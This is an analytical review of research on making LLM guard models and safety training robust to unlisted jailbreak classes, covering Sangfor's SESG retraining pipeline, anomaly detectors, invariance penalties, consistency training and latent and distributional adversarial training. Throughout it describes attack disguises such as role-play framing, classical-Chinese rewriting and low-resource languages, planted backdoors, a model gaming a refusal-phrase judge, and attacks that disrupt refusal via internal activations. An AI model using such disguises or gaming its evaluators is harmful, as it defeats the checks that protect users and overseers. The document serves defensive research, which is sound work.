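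Ming and colleagues studied six threats in detail. Three are disguises: classical-Chinese rewriting, role-play framing and mathematical-symbolic obfuscation. The other three are kinds of harm: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and gambling facilitation. The researchers don't report, in the main text or the appendix, how many of the six the automatic search found first. It found at most three first, because it looks only for kinds of harm. Gambling may not be one of them, since the researchers use it as an example of something a customer might report.

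They also don't report how many clusters reached the blue team or how many of those were real threats. The published results therefore provide evidence about how well SESG fixes a known gap, but very little about how well it finds an unknown one.

### From 30 examples to 4,000

Once the blue team confirms a threat, it describes the threat, including what does and doesn't count, and attaches at least 30 examples. Ming and colleagues keep this human step partly because it makes the system harder to poison with misleading traffic. Several language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless.

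The harmless half prevents the guard model from learning a new shortcut. If every example of a disguise were harmful, the model could learn to block anything in that disguise, so SESG also writes harmless requests in the same form. This resembles showing both types of bird on both backgrounds in Waterbirds. For a new kind of harm, all the harmless examples must be on the same topic as the harmful ones. In the gambling round, one harmless example was a question about how financial institutions can detect illegal money flows.

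For a disguise, the system also checks that the examples cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories. The categories follow the content rules where the product operates, and they include terrorism, cybercrime, subversion of state power and damage to the nation's reputation. The procedure does not depend on which categories the operator chooses to block.

Another language model checks the labels against the blue team's description. A general question such as "is this harmful?" works badly because a betting guide and a warning against gambling share most of their words. Wrong labels would be especially damaging at the next stage, which keeps every example the guard model gets wrong.

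Generating variants of an observed attack is an older idea. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defenses one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times per strategy to generate similar examples, and the researchers trained a guard model on the results. Attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on attacks using the same strategies and 93.6% on variants that the defense had not seen. Across both test sets, average attack success was 12% when training only repeated the observed example and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts. The unseen variants were modifications of the six observed strategies, so the results don't show that the defense would generalize to an unrelated attack class. The researchers also assumed that someone could detect successful attacks after the fact. According to Anthropic's *Activating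 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company uses this technique and aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of a jailbreak's discovery.

### Choosing examples by the guard model's errors

SESG trains on only some of the 4,000 examples. It first runs the deployed guard model eight times on each example, with some randomness in the output, and records the model's verdict and confidence each time. An example is hard if at least one of the eight verdicts is wrong or the model's average confidence is 0.8 or lower. All other examples are easy.

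A single error in eight attempts is enough to make an example hard. If the model judges an example correctly 90% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Unlike JTT's error set, the hard examples therefore include many that the model usually gets right.

SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones. For the label the model handles better, it adds up to half as many easy examples as there are hard ones with that label, and for the other label, up to a quarter as many.

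In the role-play round, the guard model was blocking too much. It caught 97% of harmful requests but also flagged 67% of harmless ones, so most hard examples were harmless. The totals that Ming and colleagues report imply roughly these numbers:

| Role-play framing | Harmless examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,100 | 570 |
| Easy, added by SESG | 280 | 290 |
| Total kept | 1,380 | 860 |

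JTT and SESG both increase the influence of hard examples relative to the rest. JTT keeps every example and repeats the ones the model got wrong, while SESG uses each hard example once and discards many of the easy ones. In the two rounds that Ming and colleagues analyzed in detail, SESG's selection had roughly the effect of a JTT multiplier of three or four, far below the 100 that JTT used on Waterbirds.

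Another difference is that JTT's errors may contain a group nobody has identified, while SESG's come from examples written for a threat that people have already named and confirmed. SESG therefore uses errors to help the model learn a group, not to discover one.

### Why training on mistakes alone did worse

To test this way of choosing examples, Ming and colleagues compared four training sets for each of two threats. They measured performance by F1, which combines missed harmful requests and false alarms:

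F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful requests the model catches, FP is the number of harmless requests it flags, and FN is the number of harmful requests it misses. The researchers multiply the result by 100, so a perfect model scores 100.

| Examples kept | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | none | 52.42 | none | 84.12 |
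| Full batch | 4,000 | 97.32 | 4,000 | 98.46 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 90.06 | 1,674 | 89.37 |
| SESG's rebalancing | 2,740 | 98.61 | 2,235 | 98.44 |
| Rebalancing with the rates reversed | 2,980 | 94.00 | 2,368 | 97.26 |

The reported F1 of 89.37 is probably a mistake, because it repeats the percentage of harmful requests the model caught. The number of requests in the test set and the reported error rates give an F1 of about 93.6. At that score, training on hard examples alone still did worse than SESG's method, but by about five points instead of nine.

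This is partly because most hard examples in each category have the same label. The original guard model caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, so the hard gambling examples are mostly harmful. A model trained on hard examples alone flagged 8.8% of harmless gambling requests, compared with 1.5% after rebalancing. On role-play, where most hard examples are harmless, training on them alone made the model too lenient. It caught 89.4% of harmful requests, compared with 97.7% after rebalancing.

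But the imbalance can't explain everything. On gambling, the model trained only on hard examples also missed more harmful requests, even though most of its new training examples were harmful. On role-play, reversing the rates made the training set more imbalanced than the hard examples alone (about 70% harmless instead of 66%), yet the F1 was 97.26. Having some easy examples seems to matter more than which label they have.

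A likely explanation is that SESG starts each round from the original language model instead of the deployed guard model. The new model doesn't start with what the old one learned, so examples that were easy for the old model may still be useful for training the new one. Ming and colleagues also suggest that easy examples help preserve existing skills. The result is consistent with the weak performance Liu and colleagues found with CVaR DRO, which also ignores the easier examples.

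Rebalancing had little or no advantage in accuracy over using the full batch. The two were nearly equal on role-play. On gambling, the 1.3-point difference corresponds to 10 errors instead of 19 on a test set of 756 requests. Rebalancing had a clearer benefit in data use, with 32% fewer new examples on gambling and 44% fewer on role-play. This saving recurs in every later round, because each round trains on all the examples kept so far.

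### Retraining, release and the one failure

After training, SESG uses F1 to decide what to do with the new model:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, it writes new training examples.
- If F1 is at least 95 and has fallen by no more than 5 points on every earlier threat, the model goes into production.
- In all other cases, SESG runs a corrective stage of reinforcement learning, which penalizes missed harms more than false alarms.

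A threat that fails twice goes to the blue team.

A typical round took 16 hours: about two for people to confirm and describe the threat, five to generate examples, three to check and rebalance them, and six to train. The classical-Chinese and role-play rounds also needed the corrective stage and took 24 hours. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. The count starts when the blue team begins work on a threat, so it excludes the time before anyone notices the attack, which may well be the longest part for an unlisted attack class.

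Between April and June 2026, SESG handled 14 of the 15 new threats that Sangfor had to address. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, one with relatively little text for training AI models. SESG failed twice, and the blue team took over. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the language models that write the training examples, which are weak in such languages and so produce poor data. The 15 threats include only those that someone noticed, so the success rate doesn't account for any that Sangfor overlooked.

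For the six threats studied, F1 changed as follows:

| Threat, in order of training | First version | Just before its own round | Just after | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial-sovereignty misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling facilitation | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
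| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical-symbolic obfuscation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The model retained what it learned. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than the first version. The gains on Sangfor's own test sets may be larger than they would be on ordinary traffic, because Sangfor built those sets largely from requests the guard model had misjudged in production.

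The final model also had an F1 between 92.4 and 97.1 on three published attacks that use the same kinds of disguise. These test sets contain only harmful requests, so a model that flagged everything would score 100. The scores show that the model recognizes other versions of the disguises, but they don't measure false alarms.

The second and third columns show how the guard model did on unlisted threats, because it had not yet trained on them. Training on earlier threats raised F1 on later ones by 3 to 11 points. The round of training on the threat itself then added 11 to 74 points. Adding known attack classes to the training data therefore helped a little with missing classes, but those classes still had to be found.

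The corrective stage could make the model worse at detecting an unlisted threat. In the role-play round, it raised F1 on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved F1 on all four earlier threats. But F1 on mathematical-symbolic obfuscation, which the model had not yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. SESG's release rule would not catch such a decline, because it checks only the new threat and the earlier ones.

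### AdaptiveGuard and other automatic detectors

If software could detect new attacks, a round of retraining wouldn't have to wait for someone to notice them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a guard model that looks for unusual requests and learns from them. It represents each request by a list of features and calculates how far these are from the average features of the safe and the unsafe requests in its training data:

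d_c(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

f(x) holds the features of request x, μ_c is the average for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how the features normally vary. Differences in directions where requests already vary a lot count for less. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, AdaptiveGuard treats the request as new and makes a small update to the guard model.

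Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 requests disguised in ten ways and 954 in ordinary language. It detected 95.5% of the disguised requests, and 96.8% of the requests it flagged were disguised. The guard model then needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on a new attack.

But the test was fairly easy. The guard model's training requests were all shorter than 100 characters, so length alone may have made many disguised requests look unusual. The researchers had also trained the detector on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to help it separate attacks from ordinary requests. Every request they used to update the guard model was an attack, whereas real traffic also contains unusual requests that are harmless.

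Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its detector flagged nothing for the two kinds of misinformation, because those requests use ordinary language, so the guard model never updated. The guard model's F1 was 18.80 on territorial-sovereignty misinformation and 70.05 on physical-harm misinformation. On the other four threats, the detector flagged 20% to 60% of the examples. Even when the researchers trained AdaptiveGuard on SESG's entire batch, it scored between 86.4 and 94.5, below SESG on all four.

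This is a serious weakness in AdaptiveGuard, but it doesn't show that Sangfor's own search would have found the misinformation. SESG started each round with a threat that people had confirmed, and Ming and colleagues do not report the novelty scores for these requests. Their search compares meaning instead of looking for odd wording, which should help with an unfamiliar subject. But one of their examples of territorial misinformation is a question about hot pot with a false claim about which country a city belongs to, and a general text network might well place it near ordinary questions about food.

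SESG leaves people to handle new disguises, which may be easier to detect by what they do. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human ones, reduced the overall share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. The method fails on a completely new attack because the detector labels the attack harmless and then trains on that mistake.

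Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that needs no training. It separates a suspected disguise from the request, combines the disguise with other known harmful questions, and checks whether a language model answers them. When both had false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, the monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But the monitor found some new attacks that the detector had missed. The researchers suggest using it to bring possible threats to human analysts. In Sangfor's process, people still have to find the disguises themselves. The monitor would not help with new kinds of harm, because it tests a disguise only on questions that people already consider harmful. It also can't find a disguise that works for just one request.

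*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a statistical detector that monitors a stream of attacks and scores how typical each one is of the known sources. When the overall pattern changes enough, the detector alerts developers that they may need to add a new source or recalibrate their defenses. A guard model would still screen individual requests. Because the detector tracks changes among attacks, it is probably better suited to finding a new family of recognizable jailbreaks than a harm that looks like ordinary traffic.

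## Training for unseen attacks without finding groups

Sangfor's process and the automatic detectors can strengthen a guard model only after an attack has appeared. Other researchers try to prepare a language model for attack disguises it was not trained on, without first finding the groups on which it fails. If this training worked well enough, developers would have less need to find unlisted attack classes.

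### The V-REx penalty

One approach is to train on several versions of each harmful request and penalize the model for doing better on some than on others. The idea comes from invariant learning. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a penalty simpler than the one in invariant risk minimization (IRM). Their method, V-REx, penalizes differences in risk, the average loss in an environment:

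minimize over θ: Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β · Var(R₁(θ), …, R_m(θ))

Rₑ is the risk in environment e, m is the number of environments, and β is the weight on the variance. On the colored digits, a model that uses color has a different risk in each of the two training environments, while a model that uses shape has the same risk in both, so a large β favors shape. V-REx scored 68.7% at test, about the same as IRM.

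It reached that score by doing worse in training, with 71.5% accuracy compared with 87.4% for ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues argue that a method may have to raise the risk in the environment where it performs best to generalize well. But they warn that V-REx can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from noisy data, so it can make predictions equally bad in every environment. On four standard benchmarks, with settings chosen on data from the training environments, V-REx, IRM and ordinary training scored within about 1.5 points of one another.

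### Anchor Invariance Regularization

In safety training, raising the risk in the best environment can be harmful. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats different versions of the same request as environments, which it calls contexts. A simple rule can check the answer in some contexts, such as multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended ones another language model has to judge the reply, and the model in training may learn to score well with the judge without behaving safely. The risk in each context is the negative of the average reward.

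For two contexts, the V-REx objective amounts to

½ · (Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4) · (Rₐ − Rₒ)²

Rₐ is the risk in the rule-checked context, Rₒ is the risk in the open-ended one, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose Rₐ is 0.1, Rₒ is 0.5 and λ is 5. The average risk is 0.30 and the penalty is 0.20, for a total of 0.50. If Rₐ rises to 0.3 and Rₒ stays the same, the average risk rises to 0.40 but the penalty falls to 0.05, so the total falls to 0.45. Training can therefore lower the total by only making the model worse. Wang and colleagues prove that such a step exists whenever λ is larger than 1 divided by the gap in risk (here 2.5), as long as the model can change Rₐ without changing Rₒ.

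Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), names the rule-checked context as the anchor and uses a different penalty:

Σ over every context c except the anchor: (R_c(θ) − sg[R_anchor(θ)])²

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that the training software treats the anchor's risk as a fixed number when computing model updates, so the penalty never rewards a higher anchor risk. The anchor's performance can still change, because all contexts share the same parameters and the ordinary reward also affects training.

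The penalty pushes the model to improve its open-ended replies when they earn less than the anchor, and holds the model back when they earn more. AIR treats the excess as a sign that the model is gaming the judge, so the penalty would also hold back a genuine improvement.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a model with downloadable weights, on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics. For each item, they built a group of anchors and open-ended variants. The safety anchors required answers in strict formats that a rule could check, and the open-ended variants put the same harmful request into common jailbreak templates. The basic training method, GRPO, samples several replies to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. AIR adds its penalty to GRPO and uses the same replies to estimate the gap between anchor and open-ended rewards. They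 also trained the model on the same groups with GRPO alone and with GRPO plus V-REx.

The main measure, group accuracy, counts a group as correct only if the model handles every version of the request correctly. AIR raised average group accuracy across the three subjects from 56.7% to 69.4% (12.71 percentage points) on test items built like the training data. On items outside the training distribution, which were generated by a different model and used a different method of constructing prompts, it rose from 23.1% to 56.5% (33.49 points).

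The safety results alone were:

| Safety items | Accuracy, same construction | Group accuracy, same construction | Accuracy, different construction | Group accuracy, different construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.9% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82.2% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 60.8% |

The gain from AIR is large, and it also appeared with a second training method, GSPO, which raised group accuracy on the differently constructed items from 16.7% to 63.7% when AIR was added. The evidence that V-REx does harm is weaker. The other percentages imply test sets of 104 and 102 groups, but 35.4% of 104 is not a whole number, so that figure may contain an error. On the differently constructed items, V-REx solved 9 groups, compared with 14 for GRPO alone.

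As the theory predicts, V-REx did much less damage on mathematics, where rules can check most answers. AIR also brought no gain on mathematics items built like the training data (63.7%, against 64.6% for GRPO alone).

In another test, the researchers replaced the judge for open-ended replies with a crude rule that gave full reward to any reply containing a stock refusal phrase. The model trained with GRPO alone learned to earn this reward but did badly when a stricter judge evaluated its replies. With AIR, the model also earned the reward but kept much more of the behavior the anchors had taught it.

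AIR assumes that an unseen disguise resembles the listed contexts closely enough for the learned consistency to carry over. People chose those contexts, from the answer formats to the jailbreak templates, whereas EIIL infers its environments from a model's bias. The test items from outside the training distribution were built differently, but Wang and colleagues did not hold out a whole attack class, so the 60.8% doesn't measure performance on an unseen class. AIR also doesn't identify which disguises developers left out. Group accuracy can show that a model fails on a version of a request only if someone has written that version.

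### Consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe a related method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They have a model answer a plain request, then train it to give the same answer when extra text surrounds the request. A second version trains the model's internal activations on the longer request to match those on the plain one, again with a stop-gradient. Both versions made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with users' wrong answers, and the first reduced jailbreaks more.

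This training strengthens good behavior the model already has but doesn't teach it new good behavior. If the model would help with a kind of harm when asked plainly, it learns to help with the disguised version too. The method is therefore better suited to unlisted disguises than to unlisted kinds of harm.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether the protection extends to cases outside the training data. A list of harmless-looking biographical facts can lead a model to adopt the persona of a harmful historical figure. The researchers trained a model to resist this for one figure and tested it on 43 others. Training the model to match answers stopped it from adopting any of the personas. In another experiment, training against jailbreaks in the same way also reduced undue agreement with users.

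But the methods that match internal activations worsened some models' tendency to write increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their answers. A developer can't assume that training against one failure leaves the others unchanged.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) does not need a list of disguises. Ordinary adversarial training searches for small changes to an input that make the model fail, then trains on the changed inputs. It often gives little protection against other kinds of change. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, instead alter the model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next:

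minimize over θ: Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with the size of each δᵢ at most ε

The function f stands for the layers before the change and g for the layers after it. For each example, the algorithm finds the change δᵢ that raises the loss most, then updates the model to give the right answer despite that change. The reasoning is that inner layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form, so a failure that is hard to trigger by searching through inputs may be easier to trigger by changing the activations. Some of the altered activations could not arise from any real input.

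Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on attacks not used in training. They also planted backdoors, hidden responses to a particular trigger, and then trained further on clean data without triggers. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which for text altered the numbers that represent the words.

The results were best on images. For 18 unseen kinds of attack, LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a pasted patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature of the image. Ordinary adversarial training often made the image network more vulnerable to the unseen attacks.

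The advantage was much smaller on text. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, it was about 1%, both on adversarial examples written by people and on backdoors. In the language model Llama 2 7B, LAT removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. With some settings, every method, including LAT, strengthened the backdoors.

The experiments did not include jailbreaks. There is also some doubt about how unforeseen the attacks were, because LAT is sensitive to which layer is altered, and Casper and colleagues chose that layer by comparing both ordinary and robust performance. A developer couldn't tune the method this way against an unknown attack.

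*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) later adapted LAT to jailbreaks. Its targeted version alters the model's activations to draw out a specific harmful reply, then trains the model to refuse anyway. This requires examples of harmful requests and replies, but not of disguised requests. The researchers combined it with refusal training and a related form of adversarial training, and tried six attacks on Llama 3 8B. The most successful attack worked 48.8% of the time on the original model, 14.3% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the combination.

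They also tried to remove backdoors from five models without knowing the triggers and with only a vague idea of the planted behavior. A standard method that trains on preferred and rejected replies had little success, but adding LAT to it worked much better on all five. This is good evidence that a developer can weaken a hidden failure without finding the input that triggers it.

LAT needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness, according to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026). That paper trains models on abstract character traits instead of listed harms and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a more efficient form of LAT that does not retrain all of the model's parameters.

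Training against internal changes can also create a new weakness. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how Llama 2 7B represents the decision to refuse. After LAT, two internal directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in how its activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, up from about 54% in the original model. When the researchers disrupted refusal with a signal taken from the original model, the LAT model resisted better. But when they used each model's own signal, the LAT model refused only 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original and 38.1% for a model with ordinary adversarial training. The difference between the LAT and original models is small enough that it could be chance. Such an attack requires access to the model's internals, so it matters mainly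 for models with downloadable weights.

LAT assumes that an unseen attack would affect the chosen layers in much the same way as the changes made in training. It doesn't show developers what they missed, because the changes are lists of numbers, and a person can't tell from them what kind of request would have the same effect.

### Distributional adversarial training

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (February 2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues found a serious weakness in LAT's protection. They tested a Llama 3 8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Four attacks each succeeded on at most 15% of 100 harmful tasks, but a fifth, which takes its wording from a generative text model, succeeded on 94%.

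Hu and colleagues explain such failures by splitting the remaining risk into two parts. A gap in attack strength exists when training has not found the worst possible change to each request it uses. A gap in data coverage exists when the training requests represent only a small part of what people might write. Two quantities express this:

R_pop(θ) = the average of max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) over the whole population of harmful requests x and replies y

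R_emp(θ) = the same average over the training set

Adversarial training searches for a better δ, which closes the gap in attack strength. But it minimizes R_emp, and R_pop can remain high if the training set is narrow. A model may then withstand elaborate attacks and still fail when someone rewords or translates a request.

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) widens the training data with a text-diffusion model. An ordinary language model writes left to right, so it predicts a reply from a request, whereas a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can generate requests that would plausibly come before a given harmful reply. For each harmful task in the training set, the researchers generated 1,000 requests and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, which gave 1,600 in total. They then applied adversarial training to these requests, altering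 the numbers that represent the words. Another term in the training loss kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to its original ones.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model still answered.

| Training | Most successful of four older attacks | Diffusion-based attack | Tasks on which any attack succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
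|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| LAT | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT, the next best method | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion data without adversarial training | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The fourth row supports the split into two gaps. Wider data alone protected the model against the diffusion-based attack but not against one of the older ones. LAT protected against that older attack but not the diffusion-based one. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of tasks with DAT and 75% with the next best method.

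More varied data also helped. As the number of generated requests per task rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion-based attack fell from 54% to 22%. The quality of the requests mattered too. At equal willingness to answer harmless requests, the model resisted this attack on 78% of tasks after training on the 16 most effective requests, 46% after training on a single effective request per task, and 39% after training on the 16 least effective.

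But the diffusion-based attack is a favorable test for DAT, because the same method generates both the training data and the attack. The comparison shows that the other defenses had a weakness, and that DAT fixes much of it once someone knows how to sample attacks that exploit it. It doesn't show that DAT would withstand a class of attacks generated another way. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense rewording and translation as motivation, but their main tests include neither.

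They also prove a bound on how far the risk on the generated data can be from the risk on the whole population:

|R_pop(θ) − R_diff(θ)| ≤ 2Mε

R_diff is the risk on requests from the diffusion model, M is the largest possible size of the loss, and ε measures how much the distribution of these requests differs from that of real ones (0 means no difference, 1 means no overlap). At ε = 1 the bound is trivial, because two risks between −M and M can't differ by more than 2M. The researchers don't estimate ε, and it could well be close to 1 for something as varied as text. Keeping only the most effective requests also changes the distribution, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the data they trained on.

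The main assumption is that the diffusion model's range of plausible requests includes what future attackers will write. An attack in an artificial notation or a low-resource language could easily fall outside that range. Attacks in low-resource languages defeated Sangfor's system.

Unlike LAT, DAT produces attacks that people can read. The 1,600 requests all worked against the original model, and some may share a disguise that no one had listed. But DAT uses them only for training and doesn't sort them into groups or identify what they have in common. A developer who used only DAT would have a more robust model without any new attack classes to list or a separate test of whether the next version still resists these attacks.

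## A group-discovery procedure for safety data

Studying a reference model's errors could show a developer which attack classes a model fails on, unlike training on generated attacks or altered activations. Researchers have tried parts of this approach on preference data, refusal training and guard models. No published study seems to test the full procedure on safety data, from studying a reference model's errors to naming attack classes and retraining the model.

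### Tests on preference data, refusal training and guard models

Preference data record which of two responses to a request a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict these choices, then scores a language model's replies during training. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, added a step modeled on EIIL. They trained Llama 2 7B with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 161,000 training comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. A small classifier sorts the model's replies into two groups so that their average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible. The language model then learns to raise the overall return and narrow the difference:

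maximize over θ: average return − β · Var(R₁, R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the average returns of the two groups, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The classifier and the language model keep updating in turn, whereas EIIL freezes its reference model before it searches for groups.

On harmful prompts, human evaluators preferred this method's replies to those from standard reinforcement learning in 38.7% of comparisons, preferred the standard replies in 25.8%, and rated the rest as ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, the split was 40.4% to 25.9%. The gap narrowed to 31.1% to 30.1% when the researchers removed the grouping, so most of the gain came from the groups. But the method only tied (29.6% to 29.5%) with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

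Zheng and colleagues do not name the groups. Rewards rise quickly in one and slowly in the other, but this difference may reflect how hard the requests are more than any disguise they share. As with V-REx, the model can also reduce the penalty by doing worse on the group where it does better.

In refusal training, the method most similar to error upweighting is in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* by Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026). They took 5,000 harmful requests from a public jailbreak collection, had Llama 3 8B answer each one 64 times, and counted how many answers at least two of three guard models classified as harmful. The model failed sometimes but not always on 2,388 requests. They trained it on either the hardest half of these or a random half, using its own safe answers as targets. In some runs they added an equal number of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

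| Llama 3 8B, training data | Successful attacks | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Random half and harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% |

With the lookalikes included, choosing the hardest requests cut successful attacks by about three points but raised refusals of harmless requests by 19 points. On a smaller model, attack success similarly fell from 6.8% to 3.4%, while refusals rose from 52.4% to 66.2%. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from the models refusing anything suspicious more often.

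The selection rule could also exclude an unlisted attack class. If an attack works every time, the model has no safe answer to learn from, so the researchers drop the request. This removed only five of the 5,000 requests, and they suggest having a stronger model write the missing answers. Disguised requests are harder to handle when the three guard models wrongly judge the answers harmless. The model then appears never to fail on these requests, so they don't enter the training pool either.

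The evidence on detecting malicious prompts is less encouraging. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. He measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn. Neither reweighting individual examples nor balancing the classes closed the gap.

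Fomin's explanation is that the shortcut was the prompt's source dataset. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognizing a prompt's source often revealed its label. JTT needs training examples on which the shortcut fails, because otherwise a model that uses the shortcut makes no errors that could reveal it.

### From errors to named attack classes

A developer could combine the methods for finding and correcting failure groups in five steps:

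1. Train a reference model, either stopping early or testing each example on a model that did not train on it.
2. Collect misses (harmful requests that the model accepts) separately from false alarms (harmless requests that it flags or refuses).
3. Cluster each collection, once by subject and once by phrasing.
4. Have people check the labels, name the clusters, and test each name on other examples.
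5. Give the confirmed groups more weight or gather more examples of them, then retrain.

For the first step, XRM avoids having to choose when to stop training. When one of its two networks confidently disagrees with a label in the half of the data it hasn't trained on, XRM may replace the label with that network's answer, so that the other network learns the same mistake. For a yes-or-no task, the probability of replacement at each training step is 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence, so a label is replaced 80% of the time at 90% confidence. This strengthens any shortcut the networks share, so this reference model should never go into production.

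The final error set contains every example that at least one network gets wrong according to the original label. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that replace the most labels, which requires no group labels. They found that XRM needs both the held-out halves and the label replacement. But like EIIL, XRM does badly on MCOLOR, where it scored 57% with Group DRO, compared with 85% for ordinary training.

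Attackers often reuse templates, so near-copies of a request should go in the same half. Otherwise a network could learn a disguise from one copy and recognize it in the other, and the attack would be left out of the error set.

Separating misses from false alarms keeps the more common kind of error from dominating, as toxic comments did in JTT's error set for CivilComments. The two also need different remedies, since adding harmful examples addresses misses and adding harmless ones addresses false alarms.

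To cluster requests by phrasing, a developer could have a language model describe how each one is written, without mentioning its topic, and then cluster the descriptions. Reviewers should check the labels in a cluster before naming it, since mislabeled examples need correction instead of extra weight.

*What's in My Human Feedback?*, by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), includes a useful test for descriptions of patterns in data. One language model reads five examples that strongly show a pattern and describes it. A second model judges whether 300 other examples fit the description, and the researchers keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the original pattern. For an attack class, the developer should also check the error rate on all requests that fit the description.

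In the last step, new examples are likely to help more than repeating old ones, because they vary the wording. As at Sangfor, the training set should also include harmless requests in the same disguise and some examples the old model handled well.

### A class of 100 examples

Suppose a safety dataset has 100,000 examples, and 100 of them belong to an unlisted attack class. The reference model fails on 80 of those 100 and on 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 examples. The class then makes up 3.8% of the errors (80 of 2,078), compared with 0.1% of the data.

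Now suppose the developer repeats every error 50 times, as JTT would, and that half of the 1,998 other errors are wrong labels:

| Examples | Number | Training weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted class (80 errors, 20 correct) | 100 | 4,020 | 2.0% |
| Other errors, wrong label | 999 | 49,950 | 24.7% |
| Other errors, correct label | 999 | 49,950 | 24.7% |
| All remaining examples | 97,902 | 97,902 | 48.5% |

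The class gets 20 times its original share of the weight, but the wrong labels get about 12 times as much weight as the class. A higher multiplier would not solve this, because the class's share of the weight can't exceed its 3.8% share of the errors.

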